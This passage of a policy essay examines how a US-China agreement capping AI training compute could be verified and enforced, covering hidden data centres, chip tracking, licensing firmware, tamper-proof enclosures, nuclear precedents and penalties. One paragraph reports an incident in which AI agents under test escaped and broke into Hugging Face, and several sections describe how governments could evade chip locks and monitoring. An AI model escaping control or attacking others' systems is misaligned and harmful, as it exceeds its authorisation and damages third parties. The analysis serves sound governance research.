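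The margin is much smaller for a whole country. Five per cent of a million chips is 50,000, which could reach the threshold in 58 days if the operators could link their spare capacity. Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods of distributed training make this easier. They see promise in restricting the connections between small groups of chips, for example groups of 128. Each group could still run models that answer users' questions, but could not exchange enough data with other groups to train a large model efficiently.

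The proposed equipment has also changed. Shavit's scheme relies on software inside the chip, which needs security features that many older chips lack. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds devices outside the chip, such as taps on the cables between chips and meters that measure their power use, some of which could be fitted to existing hardware. Neither method is ready, and repeating part of a rival's training also requires a computing facility that both governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

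### Finding a hidden data centre

None of this helps with undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres drawing more than about 10 megawatts (MW), enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Their cooling equipment makes these buildings recognisable. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can fit into 2,000 square metres, so a row of cooling towers is unusual for a building of its size. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container.

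The 10 MW limit comes from a test of a single image-recognition program, which identified every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. The limit also holds only if nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. Electricity records could help, but a cheating government can control its own power companies. A steady load of 10 MW could also belong to a cryptocurrency mine. American officials have identified 137 such mines in the United States, some with a capacity of up to 500 MW.

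Another approach is to count chips. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million and leave about a million unaccounted for. About a tenth of those would be enough to equip a secret site with 100,000 chips.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't tell you where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the world's chips, though it was not meant to include smaller sites. A government could order a company to send 100,000 chips to a secret location, and they would still appear under the company's name. Inspectors would have to count the chips in person to notice they were missing.

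Scher and Thiergart nevertheless prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, because only a few companies can make advanced chips and because many small sites may be able to train a model together. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. Any chips they miss would age, but better algorithms could make those old chips more useful.

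Some people have suggested that a government could hide a data centre under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether one could hold 100,000 H100s. Power and cooling would be manageable, and satellites would probably not detect the heat except in shallow, calm water. Maintenance would be much harder. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour, and technicians could not walk in to replace a cable. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites or disguised factories more likely.

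They also find that an underwater site would be most visible during construction and maintenance. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, the closest equivalent to the pressure vessels such a site needs, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables. A rival might also notice construction on land months before training starts, as the United States did with the Krasnoyarsk radar. A government that uses an existing building for the training would give no such warning.

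### How long would a covert run take?

At 40% of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP a second and need about 289 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how the time changes with the size of the site. The last column applies if better algorithms can produce an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute.

| Hidden H100s | Approximate power | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP | Days with a tenth of the compute |
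|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 2,894 | 289 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 289 | 29 |
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | 29 | 3 |

The earlier example, in which 20,000 H100s finished the training run in eight weeks, assumed that the chips ran at nearly full speed. At 40% of full speed they would need almost 21 weeks, so the five-month detection lag would still be slightly too long to catch the run before it finished.

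With the same lag, the rival would find a site with 10,000 chips about halfway through its run. It would then have four and a half months to stop the run, less than the six-month enforcement gap in the example. A site with 100,000 chips would finish its run four months before anyone had evidence of it. If inspectors based their detection goals on breakout time, as the IAEA does, they would have to aim to detect a run at the larger site in less than a month.

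A government therefore has to trade speed against concealment, because a site large enough to finish quickly is hard to hide, while a small one gives the rival most of a year to find it. Efficiency gains weaken this trade-off. If a model that now takes 10^26 FLOP needs only 10^25, a government can train it below the threshold without declaring anything, a problem Daley also raises. The parties could lower the threshold to 10^25, but a government could then break the rule in 289 days with a 1,000-chip site that looks like an ordinary building in satellite images. Better hardware has a similar effect. With chips that did three times as much work per watt, a site equivalent to 10,000 H100s would need only about 3 MW.

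The detection lags in these comparisons are assumed, but an accident in July 2026 provides a measured one. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI therefore took about nine days from the start of the attack to identify its own agents as the probable source. Hugging Face spent part of that time on forensic work. The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that it used a Chinese model for this because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

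The agents violated no treaty, and one accident is weak evidence about the average. A secret training run would probably take longer than nine days to detect, because it has no victim to raise the alarm and its operator would be hiding the evidence. But a training run lasts weeks instead of three days, which leaves more time to notice it. If a rival learned of a run on 100,000 chips after nine days, it would have 20 days to respond.

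News of a violation may also take time to reach a government. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, no American federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and the voluntary accord companies signed at the White House in September 2026 sets no deadlines for reporting them. The United States and China agreed that month to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but neither government can report incidents it doesn't know about.

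### What a late discovery costs

Nitze could tolerate some hidden missiles because they would lose value without flight tests and trained crews. A finished AI model needs neither. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and fit on a single hard disk. Shavit points out that nobody could detect the copying and that the model could run on ordinary consumer graphics chips. The violating government could use it the same day, for example to look for weaknesses in a rival's computer networks. The model will eventually fall behind newer ones, but the government may have achieved its aims by then.

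Stopping the run early greatly limits what the violator gains. If inspectors shut it down at 60% of the threshold, the violator keeps a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which the agreement allows anyway. After the threshold, every extra day of training adds to what the violator can keep.

Late detection does less harm if the violator needs a lot of compute to use the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore covers mass deployment as well as training, since both can occupy thousands of chips for months. Suppose one copy of the model needs eight H100s. A government that wanted to run 100,000 copies as a research workforce would need 800,000 chips, which would be very hard to hide. It could use declared data centres instead, but then it would have to disguise the model as a permitted one. One check against this, listed in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to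 pace AI development* by Amodo, a developer of verification tools, is proof that a data centre is running a specific model that has passed agreed tests.

Limits on deployment can reduce a violator's gain from a secret model by preventing some uses, but they cannot reliably eliminate that gain, because the hidden chips that trained the model can also run it. A secret site with 10,000 H100s could switch to running 1,250 copies as soon as training ended, with no new equipment for satellites to detect. A weapons laboratory or a team of hackers might need far fewer copies.

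### Combining several kinds of evidence

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said in September 2026 of AI promises from China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify," according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Harack and colleagues, however, think governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Sacks is right that no tested system exists today, but that is partly because governments have not built one.

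*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification:

- security features in the chips
- taps on the connections between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer should eventually be able to verify compliance on its own, so that a cheater would have to defeat all six. The working paper treats satellite images as a supplement because they are easier to evade. It also warns that cheaters could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. Governments could start using whistleblowers and interviews much sooner.

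People may be especially useful for detecting hidden sites, where inspectors cannot install a sensor. The sampling formula gives a rough idea of the odds. Suppose a site needs one worker for every 200 chips and each worker has a 0.1% chance of talking in any month. A site with 100,000 chips has 500 workers, and the chance that at least one talks during its 29-day run is about 38%. A site with 10,000 chips has only 50 workers, but its run lasts ten times as long, so the chance is the same. Including construction workers would raise it. The percentages are invented, and a government could lower the odds by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely. That would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, so the layers of detection are not fully independent.

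*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious. It says that verification methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take further research and testing. It groups the options into verification based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure, and treats these as complementary, whereas the six-layer design aims for each layer to work alone. It also discusses how to turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check. For example, "no undeclared run above 10^26 FLOP on registered chips" is specific enough to check, unlike "no dangerous AI". The paper appeared in November 2026, two months after Sacks dismissed verification.

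### Does better monitoring expose more secrets?

Daley doubts that better technology will be enough, because anything that reassures the inspecting side may also help it spy. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Each inspection could show whether a tremor had been an earthquake or a bomb, but it was also a chance to spy. The governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

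Daley thinks AI could produce a vicious circle. A government that fears spying restricts access, its rival becomes less certain about compliance and asks for more access, and the fear of spying grows. Better analysis can make this worse. Reports on chip use may reveal when a laboratory starts its experiments or how often its machines break down, especially when a rival combines the reports with satellite images and hiring data.

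This argument is stronger for some methods than others. A satellite can photograph a data centre without its owner's permission, so an agreement adds little to what a rival can already see from orbit. A register of chips is more sensitive because it reveals where the compute is, and Teague and colleagues note that deterrence between AI powers depends on being able to locate it. A tap on the cables between chips could be even more sensitive, because a compromised tap might copy the model.

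Cryptography could allow more frequent monitoring without exposing more secrets, provided each check is narrow and both sides trust the device that performs it. An article in Lawfare explains that one side can run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to the other without showing the data. A device at a data centre could report each day whether unexplained chip time had passed the limit. As long as it had not, the rival would learn almost nothing about the laboratory's schedule. Daily reports would also cover the months between quarterly inspections.

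Daley's argument is stronger when the answer is yes. Inspectors then have to find out what the chips were doing, which may have been work on a secret military project. He accepts that cryptography can limit what a single check reveals, but adds that it cannot stop intelligence agencies from combining the result with other information. It also cannot determine how much uncertainty a government should accept.

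Negotiators would have to choose which runs the system must catch, how quickly and with what probability. By the calculations above, detection within 90 days would be soon enough for a hidden site with 10,000 H100s, as long as the response took effect within the next six months. At a site with 100,000 H100s, the run would have ended two months before the 90-day limit.

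## Can an agreement remove the ability to violate it?

A government with 100,000 H100s at a hidden site could finish a forbidden training run before anyone had evidence of it. Negotiators might therefore prefer an agreement that leaves no government able to complete such a run. American officials considered a similar idea for the atomic bomb in 1946 and disagreed about whether it would make punishment unnecessary.

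### The Baruch Plan

Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee on the international control of atomic energy. Five consultants did most of its work, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and their chairman, David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. Their Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 warned against relying on inspections alone, because as long as governments could run their own enrichment plants, inspectors would have to judge whether each owner was secretly preparing to make bombs.

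The consultants wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to control the world's uranium supplies and run every plant that could produce material for a bomb. Governments could still use small research reactors and medical isotopes. Inspectors would no longer have to judge anyone's intentions, because any enrichment plant outside the Authority would break the rules, whatever its purpose.

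A government could still send soldiers to seize an international plant on its soil. The consultants wanted the Authority to spread its plants among countries, so that a seizure would not give anyone a decisive lead. A seizure would be unmistakable, and other governments would learn of it before the aggressor had built its bombs.

The report also suggested that "denaturing", or mixing nuclear fuel with other isotopes to make it useless for weapons, could help. Within weeks, government scientists had to clarify that denaturing would make a bomb harder to build but could not remove the danger by itself.

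The financier Bernard Baruch, President Harry Truman's choice for the task, presented the American proposal to the United Nations that June. Baruch kept the Authority but thought a warning was not enough. He asked for "an international law with teeth in it", with set punishments for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or doing dangerous work without a licence. The Security Council's permanent members would not be able to veto a punishment.

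Acheson thought Baruch's provision for punishment added nothing to the treaty and would almost certainly make the Soviet Union reject it. Punishing a great power could mean war, and no voting rule could settle in advance whether other governments would fight one. A warning would at least give them time to decide. Baruch replied that governments might do nothing with the warning unless they had already agreed on a punishment. Both objections were sound. Acheson could not say what would happen after a violation was detected, a question Iklé later raised, and Baruch could not explain who would punish a country with a large army.

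The Soviet Union objected to both parts of the plan. The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working, while the Soviet Union would have to open its mines and stop its bomb project much earlier. American allies would probably have a majority in the Authority, which would then control part of the Soviet economy. Without a veto, the same majority could vote to punish Moscow. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months.

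The UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet consent the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe concluded from this episode that radical plans for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival. But this support can be weak and cynical, because some people back such a plan expecting the other side to refuse it. They also found that secrecy probably did harm, and that officials were improvising more than following a strategy.

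A milder plan might have failed too, since Stalin's scientists were already working on a bomb. But the negotiations exposed a difficulty for any agreement based on prevention. A government has to give up its means of making the weapon before it can be sure its rival has done the same, and the side that is behind worries that it will stay behind.

### Chips that need a licence

One way to apply the idea to AI is to make every chip depend on outside permission. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a simple version. A regulator issues each licence as a small file that contains the number of the chip, the number of the licence and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator also adds a cryptographic signature, which lets the chip recognise a forgery. The chip then does the following:

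1. When it starts, it looks for a correctly signed licence that carries its own number and that it has not used before.
2. If it finds none, it refuses to compute.
3. If it finds one, it permanently records that the licence is used and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter runs down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

The chip does not need an internet connection for this, because its owner can request licences by email and load them by hand.

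Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a chip would use that up in just under a week. In that time, 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would perform about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a quarter of the threshold in the reference agreement. If both governments had to sign each licence, either could stop a suspicious run within a week by refusing to renew. This assumes the other side had not saved up licences, so Petrie suggests regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing new ones.

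The meter measures how long a chip has worked, but not what it has worked on. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes counting FLOP instead, and calls the result a pause button for governments or an international body. But a separate FLOP count for each chip still doesn't show what the chip worked on. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips takes 10^21 FLOP per chip, and each chip would do the same amount of lawful work in 29 days. The regulator still needs inspections or records to decide who should get a licence.

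To cover chips that companies had already bought, Petrie hoped to change their *firmware*, the built-in software that controls a chip. According to Nvidia's public documents, the H100 seems to have the security features this requires, but older chips may lack them. The owner also has to install the update. Petrie suggests that manufacturers could make the warranty depend on installing it, or that governments could make it a condition for buying more chips. These incentives might persuade a cloud company, but not a government that has hidden chips for a secret project, and those chips would go on working without a licence.

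In April 2024 Petrie estimated that engineers could build a first working version in three months and that manufacturers could deploy licensing within a year. A more secure version built into new chips would take two to four years. He expected physical attacks on the firmware version to be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips. That would give some protection against smugglers, but less against a government, which has laboratories and time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to agree on limits to AI development, so it has no obvious reason to play down the technology. Yet MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, published in 2026, warns that manufacturers did not design the security of current chips to stop a well-resourced attacker.

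Licensing also gives somebody the power to switch off a country's AI. Harack and colleagues compare three ways to assign that power. If each government issues its own licences while its rival watches, either can leave the agreement and keep all its chips running. If the rival issues them, leaving could do a government serious harm, but the rival could also refuse licences during a trade dispute. If several parties must sign together, none can issue a licence in secret, but any one of them can block every licence, and so could an attack that destroyed one party's key. Harack and colleagues compare this mutual vulnerability to nuclear deterrence. Governments have accepted deterrence for decades, but they did not choose it in a negotiation, and they may be reluctant to create another such dependence.

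A government could abuse the same power at home. If it decides which chips within its borders may run, it can refuse a licence to a company that has displeased it or to a university that employs its critics.

### Rules enforced inside the casing

A more ambitious design could tell a forbidden run from ordinary work. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose putting each AI chip into a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler chip, the *guarantee processor*. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through this processor, which can check them against a set of rules. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the secret keys that the device needs to prove its identity, and it could also destroy the AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends keeping the processor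 and the enclosure independent of each other, partly so that different parties can build them.

The guarantee processors in a data centre could exchange signed messages to add up the compute a run has used across all its chips. They could then stop an undeclared run before it reached 10^26 FLOP, or refuse to start a large run until both governments had approved it. They could also encrypt the model weights so that only approved devices could use them, which would deal with the copying problem. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the devices could not determine how someone uses a result. A program that searches for security flaws performs the same computation whether its user wants to repair or exploit them. A compute threshold avoids this problem because it depends only on the amount of computation.

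Governments could change the rules through software updates that all of them, or a large majority, had signed. The devices might have to install an update every three months or stop working. No government could then release its own chips from the agreement by decree.

Both sides would have to trust the devices, and each might suspect the other of building in a hidden weakness. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. As a remedy, it suggests that two rival blocs each make a guarantee processor and that the device lock itself if the two processors disagree. This might raise the cost of the security features from about 5% of the chip's cost to 10%.

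Under the paper's proposal, inspectors would also take apart one in every thousand finished devices. If a factory slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of examining at least one. With 100 compromised devices, the chance falls to about 10%. Sampling therefore protects better against secret training, which needs thousands of chips, than against the theft of a finished model, for which a single compromised device may be enough.

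This design does not cover chips made without it. The paper proposes a census of existing chips and suggests that manufacturers might be able to recall some and add the new hardware. It would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, since intelligence agencies would likely notice a government collecting enough of them for a large run. As factories made more protected chips, the unprotected share would shrink, but the number of unprotected chips would hardly fall at first. A site with 100,000 H100s would use only about 0.5% of the 20.2 million advanced chips that Epoch AI counted.

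Estimates of how soon the devices could be ready depend on how secure they have to be. Scher and Thiergart thought in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues expect a very high standard of physical security to take several years. Harack and colleagues add that any new feature inside the AI chip would take at least a few years to spread, because new chips have to replace old ones. Some remaining problems are basic. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that AI chips produce much more heat than ordinary computer hardware, and an enclosure has to let the heat out without creating a way in. In 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still left the implementation details of such controls to future work.

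If the devices apply the same rules to everybody, they are less open to abuse than licences. Governments could also guarantee that small groups of chips may always run anything, which would leave room for ordinary research and private use. However, requiring several governments to approve each rule protects the governments from one another more than it protects their citizens. If all the governments wanted to stop people from using AI to criticise officials, the devices could help them do it.

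### Rules that bind only the honest side

Rules built into chips are supposed to prevent sudden defection. A government that had accepted them could not just order its laboratories to start a forbidden training run. If it could make its own chips, it could still leave the agreement gradually by producing chips without the rules, but its rival would have time to react.

Suppose one government secretly finds a way to disable the protections on all its chips. Its rival discovers this and wants to resume training too, but its own chips still enforce the rules, and the cheater can refuse to sign an update that would unlock them. Under an agreement based only on verification, the rival could respond immediately because its chips would not be restricted.

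The paper on security applications examines this with a simple model of a race between two blocs. Both would keep to an agreement if they valued winning about one and a half times as much as the existing balance of power, if defecting first gave a bloc at most a 75% chance of winning, and if an uncontrolled race carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. A rough version of the calculation gives nearly the same result. Let the existing balance be worth 1 and victory 1.5, and let defeat and catastrophe both be worth nothing. If *w* is the first defector's chance of winning a race that avoids catastrophe, and *c* is the risk of catastrophe, defecting first is worth

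1.5 × *w* × (1 − *c*).

With *w* at 75%, this is less than 1 when *c* is above about 11%. If the rival's locked chips raised *w* to 90%, *c*, the risk of catastrophe, would have to be above 26% to keep both sides in the agreement. Enforced rules can therefore make cheating harder but also more tempting to a government that thinks it has found a way around them.

The paper concludes that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, if the verification works. Enforced rules would be better if a few hours of cheating could decide the race, which the paper considered implausible in 2025. This conclusion also depends on near-real-time verification, which does not exist yet. The freedom to respond immediately after discovering a secret run would help a rival much less if the discovery took five months.

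### Monitored sites and chip factories

Governments could also control the chips without changing them. Under the arrangement Koopmanschap and Barten describe, every AI chip would have to be in a data centre where inspectors had continuous access and cameras and other instruments monitored the chips. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off and let the inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

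New chips would go straight from the factory to these sites, which is feasible because so few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging of AI chips. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments would stop production at any factory they could not track and, as a last resort, could stop it everywhere.

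Koopmanschap and Barten believe nobody could build a secret factory for advanced AI chips today. This could change if better algorithms allowed a dangerous model to run on simpler chips, but a factory for those chips would still be larger and easier to find than a hidden data centre using them. The main gap in such an agreement is therefore the chips a government hides before it begins.

This approach needs the least new technology. MIRI thinks inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately. But the approach may be the hardest to accept politically. The most important chip companies are in the United States or countries friendly to it, so China would depend on the United States and its partners for chips, much as the Soviet Union would have depended on an Authority full of American allies. Chinese factories would have to admit foreign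 inspectors or close. Stopping production everywhere would also deprive hospitals, universities and businesses of chips for harmless work.

Gathering chips in a few known places makes them easier to inspect but also easier to attack. Harack and colleagues suggest, though they call the idea highly speculative, that a government worried about attack could train its models at known sites but run its military models in movable containers at secret locations. If the government left the agreement, its rival could threaten its ability to develop new models but not the systems it relied on for defence.

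### What happens when a government leaves?

Built-in enforcement could in theory make penalties unnecessary. According to the paper on security applications, this would happen only if the devices were perfectly tamper-proof and blocked every violation, and if nobody had enough unprotected chips to break the rules. The paper describes these conditions as very unlikely to be met when governments first rely on the technology.

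Hardware enforcement may stop companies and criminals more easily than governments. Petrie and colleagues argue that it could work where deterrence fails, both against terrorists who don't care about punishment and against powerful states that can resist it. The argument is more convincing for terrorists, who would have to break into a device unnoticed. A powerful state can expel the inspectors, surround the data centre with soldiers and let its engineers work on the chips openly.

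Harack and colleagues accept that a host government can always seize hardware on its territory by force, even if foreigners guard it as they guard an embassy. They argue that built-in enforcement changes what the other side has to check and what a government loses by leaving an agreement, but they do not claim it would be enough to make the agreement credible.

The effect of a seizure depends mostly on how many working chips the government gets. The table assumes H100s that run at 40% of their rated speed and need no unlocking.

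| H100s seized | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days |
| 24,000 | 4 months |
| 8,000 | 1 year |

The first figure is too low, because so many chips would be hard to use efficiently in a single run. Even so, moving a country's chips into monitored sites at home would do little to lengthen its breakout time once it decided to leave the agreement. Monitoring makes a secret run difficult, but a government that seized the sites would regain working data centres.

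Locks on the chips would delay a government that left the agreement by the time it needed to remove them or make new chips. For a government with a million chips, this delay would be nearly the whole breakout time. Nobody knows how long the delay would be, partly because no government has tried to defeat a finished version of the locks. A government could practise on a few chips before leaving the agreement, so the delay might be much shorter than the one measured in an honest test.

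Another option is to keep the chips out of reach. Harack and colleagues propose data centres in neutral countries that both sides would inspect and control together. A government that left the agreement would lose the chips it had placed there. If it had only 8,000 H100s at home and could not buy more, it would need about a year to reach the threshold. Control over production matters here because no country can currently make the most advanced chips without foreign suppliers. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lengthened breakout time in a similar way.

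Countries would give up a great deal of sovereignty. A country with a million H100s would have to send more than 99% of them abroad, and its companies and ministries would do most of their AI work there. Harack and colleagues suggest that the two sides could move their chips gradually and in step, which would avoid the Soviet complaint that one side had to give up its advantage first. Even then, a neutral country hosting most of the world's AI chips would be an attractive target and might make demands of its own.

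When a violation is open, governments can also make better use of the time they gain. In the earlier example of a secret run, the rival spent two months of the six-month enforcement gap confirming that a violation had occurred. A seizure would need little confirmation, as the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had expected. If the other stages took as long as before, the response would take effect after about four months. According to the table, that would be soon enough if the government had seized fewer than about 24,000 working H100s, but three months too late if it had seized 100,000.

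During those four months the rival could respond without imposing a punishment, for example by resuming its own training to keep the other side from gaining a lead. Prevention can therefore make an agreement less dependent on punishment, but somebody still has to respond. North Korea openly expelled nuclear inspectors almost four years before its first nuclear test, yet the Security Council imposed no broad sanctions until after the test.

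## What penalties could follow an AI violation?

Suppose the United States has good evidence that China secretly trained a model, or the other way round. The wronged government could stop complying with the agreement, cut off the violator's chips or rented computing, impose economic sanctions, try to get the data centre shut down, or sabotage it. No binding AI agreement exists, so the comparison below is inferred from older regimes and how AI training works.

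| Response | Who decides | How fast it acts | Effect on the violator's gain | Use against a nuclear-armed equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending one's own restraint | The injured government | Weeks to months | Offsets the gain without removing it | Low risk |
| Cutting off cloud access | Governments that host the data centres | Hours | Stops an unfinished run on rented chips | Possible, but invites retaliation |
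| Cutting off chips | The few countries that make them | A year or more | Limits later models | Possible, but invites retaliation |
| Economic sanctions | Each government for itself | Months to years | None directly | Possible, but expensive for both sides |
| Compelled shutdown | Whoever controls the power or the chips' licences | Minutes | Stops an unfinished run but leaves saved copies | Needs consent or locks installed beforehand |
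| Sabotage or attack | The attacking government | Hours, after long preparation | Stops or delays an unfinished run but leaves saved copies | Risks a war |

The safest response to a violation is to end one's own restraint, but how much this hurts the violator depends on what the agreement prohibited. The reference agreement already allows declared training runs of any size. If the United States left the agreement in response to a secret Chinese run, it would gain only the right to train in secret too, and China might not mind much. Under a mutual pause, leaving would restart the race, and the violator would lose whatever it still hoped to gain from the pause.

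A chip embargo works slowly, because the violator's existing chips keep running. Threatening one also won't deter a country that already cannot buy the chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China but allows some under licence, such as Nvidia's H200, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Washington could threaten to stop those sales, or offer China better chips in return for compliance. In November 2026 Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. If such an offer were tied to an AI agreement, China could lose access to those chips by violating it.

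Rented computing is easier to cut off, and a run that depends on it would stop at once. On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced that companies headquartered outside the United States would need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The aim is to keep Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centres. China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures, which could include restricting exports of rare earths, as it did in 2025.

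Penalties also compete with a government's other aims. Head Topics reports that Trump put off tougher chip limits before flying to Shenzhen to meet Xi and, just before arriving, told reporters that nobody would want to "insult China". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two countries had extended a trade truce until 10 January 2027 and that Trump wanted China to do more for American farmers. Broad sanctions over a training run would put all of this at risk. An American president might well decide that they were not worth it, because sanctions have worked poorly against determined governments. The UN Security Council could not impose sanctions on either country, since both have a veto.

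### The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues

Scher and colleagues combine most of these responses in a draft treaty, which is stricter than the reference agreement because it bans training above 10^24 FLOP altogether. An Executive Council would run it, at first with only the United States and China as members. A complaint would go through these steps:

1. The complaining government notifies the suspected one, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.
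2. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the Council can call a challenge inspection. The host government must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another member may watch the site and search anyone who leaves.
3. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

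Inspectors could be on site about a week after a complaint if the Council decided at once. The 2015 deal with Iran allowed up to 24 days. Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before acting on their own.

However, the Council could easily fail to reach a decision. A challenge inspection needs the consent of every Council member, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself. With only two members, the Council would also struggle to find either one guilty over its objection, unless the accused member lost its vote.

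Protective Actions get around this veto. They include hacking a project, seizing its chips and bombing its hardware. Any member could take them if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build a superintelligence, an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The member would have to try milder measures first unless time was short, publish its reasons, and stop once the danger had passed. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action afterwards.

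Scher and colleagues put this threat in writing because they think a clear threat deters better and because written rules can limit its misuse. The argument is more convincing when the target is a small country outside the treaty than when it is one of the treaty's two leading members. A great power that had lost a data centre to an air strike would probably deny the violation, and it might retaliate even if it had promised not to. The attacker could also use its seat on the Council to block a finding that it had gone too far.

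The draft also faces a legal objection. It cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. Scher and colleagues answer that the scale and speed of the threat may require action in advance.

The low threshold gives the procedure some time to work. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in less than three days, before the suspected government had to explain itself, but it would need 289 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. If evidence arrived in the first few months, other governments could stop the run at a fraction of that size. That may or may not be early enough, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs.

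It also depends on how fast algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. After two years, the same hidden site could, in about a month, train a model that matches one needing 10^26 FLOP today. The draft therefore also bans research on more efficient training.

Destroying existing chips and closing the factories would gain far more time, perhaps a decade or longer. Scher and colleagues rejected this so that people could keep using AI for harmless purposes. They are optimistic that good verification and the political will to enforce the rules would be enough. Political will is harder to count on, since the British government had good evidence of German rearmament in 1933 and did not act on it.

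A government leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT, and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Other countries could still take Protective Actions against it after it left. But a government that left to race would be unlikely to give up its chips first, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that penalties did not stop North Korea after it withdrew from the NPT. They mention a stronger option, kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chip clusters.

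### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) doubt that governments would keep a promise to halt AI development, because militaries want the capabilities they would have to give up and each side would suspect the other of secret work. They argue that great powers can restrain each other by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

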